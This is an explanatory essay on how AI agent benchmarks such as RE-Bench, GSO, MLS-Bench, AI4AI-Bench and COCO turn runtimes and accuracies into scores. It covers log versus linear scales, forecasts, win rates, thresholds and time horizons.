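| 2 | 1.60 ms | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 ms | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.54 ms | 2.0 | 1.34 |

Progress that is steady on the log scale appears to slow on the linear scale. Someone who saw only the first year and drew a straight line would predict that agents would match the reference after two years on the log scale, but after 19 months on the linear scale. If they extended the linear forecast further, kernel runtime would reach zero after about two years and five months.

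Ratios between log scores are also easy to misread. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the finetuning script. On a log scale, doubling the score squares the speedup, so a rise from 1 to 2 would take the script from 2.9 to 8.4 times its original speed.

#### The forecast for December 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that agents would average 0.73 on RE-Bench by January 2026 and reach 1, the reference solutions' score, around December 2026. Their 95% interval for reaching 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

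One forecast of RE-Bench scores starts with a line fitted to leading models' Elo ratings, which come from people voting on which of two models gave the better answer. It then converts Elo to RE-Bench score with an S-shaped curve fitted to results from eight models. The curve levels off at 1.67, the average of the RE-Bench researchers' estimates of the highest achievable score on each task. Some such ceiling is necessary because a straight line through log scores would eventually pass any limit that the hardware sets.

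Under this model, the ratio of the score to the remaining distance, score / (1.67 − score), grows by a constant factor each year, which the two published predictions imply is roughly two. But an S-curve is almost straight near its middle, and the predictions for 2026, 0.73 and 1, are on either side of the middle, so the forecast for that year was close to a straight line with a slope of 0.3 points a year. If the kernel's score followed the average, kernels would become about 1.4 times faster each year.

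Agents reached a score of 1 about a year earlier than predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, up from 0.61 a year before. This is far above the predicted 0.73, although the date agents reached 1 was within the forecast's wide interval.

Other forecasters came closer. The median answer in a survey of 421 people was 1.1. Metaculus' *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024) shows an estimate of 0.933 from 16 forecasters. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of the project's employees expected more progress than occurred.

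Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative, because it didn't account for models that reason at length before answering and METR had put little effort into getting the best performance out of the eight models. But the method overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the benchmark's software problems by January 2026, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at the end of 2025 at 80.9%.

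Part of the gap on RE-Bench may come from how Google DeepMind measured the 1.13. Its evaluators used the best of 16 attempts on four tasks and left out the Rust and GPT-2 environments because both need internet access. If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged at least 0.68 on those two, its average over all seven environments would still have been 1 or more.

The omission also increased the share of tasks scored on a log scale from four of seven to four of five, because METR doesn't use a log scale for either missing environment. Results that beat the reference score higher on a log scale than on a linear one. For example, a kernel that takes 0.8 milliseconds and a finetuning script that takes 185 seconds average 1.00 with log scores and 0.87 with linear ones. The choice of scale can therefore change the date on which an agent's average reaches 1, although it doesn't affect when the agent beats any single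 reference.

How much further the scores can rise also depends on the assumed ceilings. Epoch AI's estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82, higher than the 1.67 that Pimpale and colleagues used. Some survey respondents predicted averages above 1.82 for the end of 2025, probably because they extended a trend without considering the limit.

Reaching the reference level also meant less than the forecast might suggest. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro's aggregate score substantially below its alert threshold for automating AI research. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are clean and give quick feedback, unlike research on codebases with millions of lines.

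Later models have gone further, but the available figures for them are METR's pass/fail success rates, which are 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line as 0.61 and 1.13 because they use a different scale. A pass/fail score jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so if many runs are just below it, a small improvement in the programs can greatly increase the success rate. Once nearly every run passes, even a tenfold speedup would leave the rate almost unchanged.

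## Scoring rules that avoid the choice or calibrate it

Some scoring rules need no transform because they use only the order of the results. Others base the shape of the scale on data about how people perform the same task. Most of these rules still require a choice between log and linear somewhere else, often where readers are less likely to notice it.

### Ranks and win rates

The win rate in *FML-bench* compares every pair of agents on every task:

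win rate of A = comparisons that A wins / ((K − 1) · N)

K is the number of agents and N is the number of tasks. A tie counts as a win for neither agent. The choice of transform can't affect comparisons between single results, but it matters if a designer averages several runtimes before comparing them.

However, a win rate counts every win the same, whatever its size. In a comparison of seven agents by Zou and colleagues, AIDE has a higher average improvement than OpenEvolve (0.178 to 0.151) but a lower win rate (49.4% to 52.8%). AIDE's whole lead in average improvement comes from one task, stopping an attacker from working out which images were in a model's training data, where AIDE averages 0.530 and OpenEvolve 0.032. A win on that task counts no more than one on an image-recognition task where the two agents average 0.011 and 0.013.

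Win rates also depend on which other agents are included. Among the first six agents, The AI Scientist v2 led Autoresearch by 58.5% to 57.4%. When Zou and colleagues added a seventh, both fell to 56.2%, although neither had changed. These figures imply that The AI Scientist v2 won about 44% of its comparisons with the seventh agent and Autoresearch won half.

Adding a third agent can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose A beats B on six of ten tasks. If the third agent beats A on eight tasks and B on four, A's win rate falls from 60% to 40%, while B's rises from 40% to 50%.

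This dependence is awkward for a benchmark built from contest tasks, where an entry's score may depend on the other entries. In *InnoGym*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) convert such scores into absolute ones and check that the ranking stays roughly the same. They accept a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.8, which, without ties, allows up to one in ten pairs of entrants to change order.

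Ranks also don't measure progress over time. If every agent's programs became twice as fast next year, every win rate would stay the same.

### Thresholds

A threshold rule scores a program 1 if its speedup S is at least some cut-off c, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's score is the share of programs that pass. "At least 2× faster" means the same as "at least 50% of the runtime saved", so the rule needs no transform, but the designer has to choose c. In *Accelerate Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes more tasks than Kimi K3 at a cut-off of 2×, and fewer at 5×.

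GSO ties its cut-off to a human programmer's result. According to Epoch AI's *GSO*, the benchmark reports how often a model achieves at least 95% of the human speedup within a set number of attempts. That sounds equally strict everywhere, but it isn't if strictness means the share of the human's gain that the agent must match:

| Human speedup | Speedup needed | Log score at the cut-off | Linear score at the cut-off |
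| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2× | 1.14× | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 2× | 1.9× | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 10× | 9.5× | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the human had made the program only 1.05 times faster, an agent could pass by returning the starting program unchanged. Such a rule needs references that are clearly more than 5% faster than the starting program.

The number of attempts matters too. An agent with a 10% chance of passing on each try has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries.

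A softer version gives partial credit for near misses. In InstaDeep's *Model Scores*, a model scores 1 if its error x is within a tolerance t, and exp(−α(x − t)/t) otherwise. With α = 1, an error of twice the tolerance scores 0.37 and one of four times the tolerance scores 0.05. Errors below the tolerance all score the same, which is sensible if the reference calculations are no more accurate than that. Runtimes have no comparable tolerance below which differences are meaningless.

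### Pass/fail RE-Bench and time horizons

METR's pass mark for RE-Bench is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours, so it depends on the transform. Suppose three experts produce kernels that take 1.6, 2.4 and 4.0 milliseconds. Averaging their log scores puts the mark at 2.49 milliseconds, while averaging their linear scores puts it at 2.67. A kernel that takes 2.6 milliseconds would therefore fail on the log scale but pass on the linear one. Using the median instead of the average would put the mark at 2.4 milliseconds on both scales.

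In METR's run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 passes 97% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45% and Gemini 3 Pro 35%. Gemini 3 Pro can have a 35% pass rate and an average score of 1.13 because the average mostly used the best of 16 attempts, while the pass rate counts every run.

METR combines these passes and failures with results from other tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the curve is

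odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The raw metric no longer needs a logarithm, but human time now has one.

RE-Bench tells this method little about a model that nearly always passes. Suppose its tasks were the only data and each took a human eight hours. The horizon would then be 8 · odds^(1/b) hours:

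| Pass rate | Odds | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62% (Opus 4.5) | 1.65 | 13 hours | 22 hours |
| 97% (Opus 4.6) | 38 | 304 hours | about 11,600 hours |

These figures show how much an estimate for Opus 4.6 would depend on the assumed slope, though they aren't METR's estimates, which also draw on other tasks. The estimate would also depend on very few failures. The exact pass rate, 0.9744, matches 38 passes in 39 runs, and a second failure in those runs would halve the horizon in the third column.

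### Capped log scores

A cap keeps the logarithm but limits how much one huge speedup can earn:

capped score = min(ln S, ln K) / ln K

Programs slower than the starting one count as 0. In an average over n tasks, no task can then contribute more than 1/n. As the cap K rises, the ranking approaches the one the plain logarithm gives, and as K falls toward 1, the rule comes to measure only whether the program got faster. In *Accelerate Bench*, changing K affected the weights of individual tasks much more than it affected the ranking.

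The same idea would limit the effect of false results in RE-Bench. If no environment could score above 2, the faulty one-microsecond kernel timing in the earlier example would give the agent an average of 0.71 instead of 1.54.

A cap on the normalized score allows larger speedups on some tasks than on others. A log score of 2 means the square of the reference's speedup, so a cap of 2 allows a 100× speedup where the reference is 10 times faster than the starting program, but only 1.44× where the reference is 1.2 times faster. For the RE-Bench kernel, that cap gives no extra credit for runtimes below 0.54 milliseconds. This has no effect if the hardware can't run the kernel faster than that, but otherwise it hides real progress, as a threshold does.

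### Curves through fixed points

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, bend each scale to fit the human results. Their benchmark has 140 tasks in which agents try to invent better machine-learning methods, and each task comes with at least three existing methods as baselines. The worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For a metric with a best possible value, the bound, the score is a power of the distance covered:

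score = u^γ, where u = (x − worst) / (bound − worst)

The exponent γ is ln 0.5 / ln u_best, which gives the best baseline a score of 0.5. Suppose the metric is accuracy, the worst baseline gets 60% and the best gets 90%. The best baseline has covered 0.75 of the distance from the worst baseline to 100%, so u_best is 0.75 and γ is 2.41. If the best baseline gets only 70%, u_best is 0.25 and γ is 0.5.

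| Agent's accuracy | Score if the best baseline is 90% | Score if the best baseline is 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With a strong best baseline, the first ten points of accuracy add 0.04 to the score and the last ten add 0.50; with a weak one, those figures are 0.50 and 0.13. This is somewhat reasonable, because the best baseline is evidence of how far people have got. But it is only one piece of evidence, and many curves pass through the same three points. Unlike the march-of-nines transform, the power curve at least gives a perfect result a finite score.

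For metrics without a bound, Lyu and colleagues use an S-shaped function. If n is the linear score with the worst baseline at 0 and the best at 1, their formula simplifies to

score = (3^n − 1) / (3^n + 1)

The best baseline scores 0.5, a result with twice its gain scores 0.8, and one with three times its gain scores 0.93. The curve smoothly caps the score at 1, however large the gain.

Normalizing a score between a worst and a best baseline doesn't determine which metric to use. If RE-Bench's starting kernel is the worst baseline and its reference is the best, an agent's kernel that runs in 0.8 milliseconds scores 0.60 when the metric is runtime, 0.72 when it is the logarithm of runtime, and 0.88 when it is runs per second.

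MLS-Bench also uses a logarithm when it combines results. A task's score is the geometric mean of a method's scores across several settings, so that success in one setting can't make up for failure in another. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.40 instead of the arithmetic mean of 0.57, and a method that merely matches the worst baseline in one setting gets 0 for the whole task.

As a side effect, the best human method doesn't average 0.5. Different baselines win on different metrics and settings, so the strongest human baselines average 42.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. That is the appropriate comparison for the 36.0 average of Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five models that Lyu and colleagues tested on the full benchmark.

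#### Two straight pieces

*AI4AI-Bench* joins two straight lines. A model that has learned nothing about the task scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible value scores 1:

below the repository's result: score = 0.1 · (x − uninformative) / (repository − uninformative)

above it: score = 0.1 + 0.9 · (x − repository) / (optimum − repository)

(For perplexity, x is the negative logarithm.) Chi and colleagues rejected a pass/fail rule set at the repository's result, partly because they want the benchmark to be usable for training agents. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, and under a pass/fail rule an agent could not tell which of these came close.

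The line bends at the repository's result, where the two pieces meet. If that result is a fraction p of the way from uninformative to optimum, a small gain just above it raises the score 9p / (1 − p) times as much as an equal gain just below it. The ratio is 1.3 for the coding task, where the repository's model solves 12.7% of problems, and nearly 20 for the task of merging image classifiers, where the repository's method is 68.6% accurate.

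The bend raises the average score of inconsistent agents. In the preference-optimization task, the repository starts at 42.4% accuracy, and an agent that changed nothing would score 0.100. A run that reaches 47.4% scores 0.178 and a run that falls to 37.4% scores 0.088, so the two runs average 0.133 even though their average accuracy is still 42.4%. This may suit researchers who can keep the better run and discard the worse one, but it overstates how well an agent performs when someone has to use all of its results.

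### Calibration by people

A designer can also replace the raw metric with the percentage of experts whose results the agent beats. Order-preserving transforms don't change this percentile, and its comparison group is stable, unlike that of a win rate against other agents. Such data is readily available from contests. According to Lyu and colleagues, MLE-bench uses medals, MLE-Dojo uses human ranks and ALE-Bench uses a leaderboard.

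Without a contest, the data are hard to collect, because many experts have to do the same task with the same starting program, hardware and time limit. If an agent beats five of ten experts, it could belong anywhere from about the 19th to the 81st percentile (95% interval). If it beats fifty of a hundred, the interval narrows to between the 40th and the 60th. The result also depends on whom the designer recruits, since it is easier to beat half of a group of graduate students than half of a group of kernel specialists.

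Percentiles can't distinguish between agents that beat every expert, because all of them score 100%. One could fit a bell curve to the experts' results and measure how far beyond it an agent lies, but then one has to choose again whether to take logs. For example, if experts' kernels have a geometric mean of 2.4 milliseconds and the standard deviation of log runtime is 0.3, a bell curve fitted to log runtimes implies that about one expert in 8,000 would match an agent's 0.8-millisecond kernel. A bell curve fitted to the runtimes themselves, with the corresponding mean and standard deviation, implies about one in 75. A few dozen experts would rarely be enough to show which curve is accurate so far from the average.

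The other human yardstick is the number of hours an expert would need to match the agent's result, as in METR's continuous time horizon. Estimating it requires timed records of each expert's best result so far. Once the agent passes the end of the experts' curve, the records give only a lower bound, and extrapolation is risky here too. Suppose experts average a log score of 0.50 on the kernel after four hours and 0.64 after eight, and an agent scores 1.64. If each doubling of time adds another 0.14, experts would need about 1,130 hours to match the agent. If the score instead grows as a power of time, they would need about 112. Longer human runs could narrow the range, but experts would have to work for weeks on each task.

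### Time to reach a target

Most of the benchmarks above give an agent a fixed budget and measure the quality of its result. A designer can instead fix the quality and measure how much work the agent needs to reach it. On the kernel task, the designer would measure the hours of work the agent needs to produce a kernel that runs in 1.6 milliseconds.

The documentation of *COCO* (2016), a platform for comparing numerical optimizers, argues for this approach. These optimizers search for the input that minimizes a function, and can learn about the function only by evaluating it. If one optimizer reaches a value half as large as another's after the same number of evaluations, the ratio generally has no useful meaning, because nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to halve the value, which depends on the function and the starting value. But if one optimizer needs 100 evaluations to reach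 a target and another needs 700, the first is seven times faster on that problem.

The argument depends on time being measured on a ratio scale. Zero evaluations means no work, so ratios and logarithms of the count are meaningful without assuming a floor. Transforming the function's values moves the target with them and leaves the count the same, at least for the many optimizers that only compare values with one another. *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking*, a later paper on the platform, repeats the claim that runtime is the only performance measure with a "generic, meaningful, and quantitative interpretation".

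The same reasoning applies to agents, and it addresses the weakness of expert percentiles. Of two agents that both beat every expert, one may take an hour to do so and the other ten. But the choice of target can decide which agent wins. If agent A gets the kernel to 2.6 milliseconds in 1 hour and to 1.6 milliseconds in 20 hours, while agent B takes 3 hours to reach the first target and 10 hours to reach the second, then A is three times as fast to the easier target and B is twice as fast to the harder one.

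Some runs never reach the target. *COCO* handles these by imagining that the user restarts the optimizer until it succeeds:

average time = total time spent in all runs up to success or failure / number of successful runs

Suppose an agent has four runs of up to 40 hours. Two reach the target, after 10 and 20 hours, and two fail. The average time per success is (10 + 20 + 40 + 40) / 2, or 55 hours. This may be too pessimistic if the failed runs would have succeeded with more time, and it is undefined if no run succeeds. It is also unreliable when successes are rare. In an example from *COCO*, four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the 5% level.

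Using many targets avoids relying on one, but the score then depends on their spacing. If many targets are spaced equally in runtime between RE-Bench's starting and reference kernels, a 2.6-millisecond kernel meets 68% of them, which is its linear score. If they are spaced equally in the logarithm of runtime, it meets 55%, which is its log score.

*COCO* has a way to space targets without choosing a transform of the metric. The designer picks a series of budgets and sets each target at roughly what a reference optimizer achieves with that budget. For RE-Bench, the targets could be what experts typically reach after one, two, four and eight hours. An agent that meets a target within the corresponding budget is then faster than the experts at that point. The designer still has to choose the budgets, which *COCO* spaces evenly on a log scale in one version of the method. But it is easier to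 judge whether an hour is a sensible budget than whether a loss of 4.0 is a sensible target.

The choice between log and linear scaling also matters when averaging over tasks. *COCO* doesn't average runtimes across different functions, because the hardest would dominate, but notes that one could average their logarithms.

The unit of work is harder to choose for agents than for optimizers. *COCO* counts function evaluations because computing time depends on the programming language and the machine. An agent also spends time and money on reading, writing code and reasoning between tests, so counting only tests would leave out much of what it spends. Hours depend on how fast the provider serves the model, and dollars depend on the provider's prices, so one agent can reach a target first while another reaches it more cheaply.
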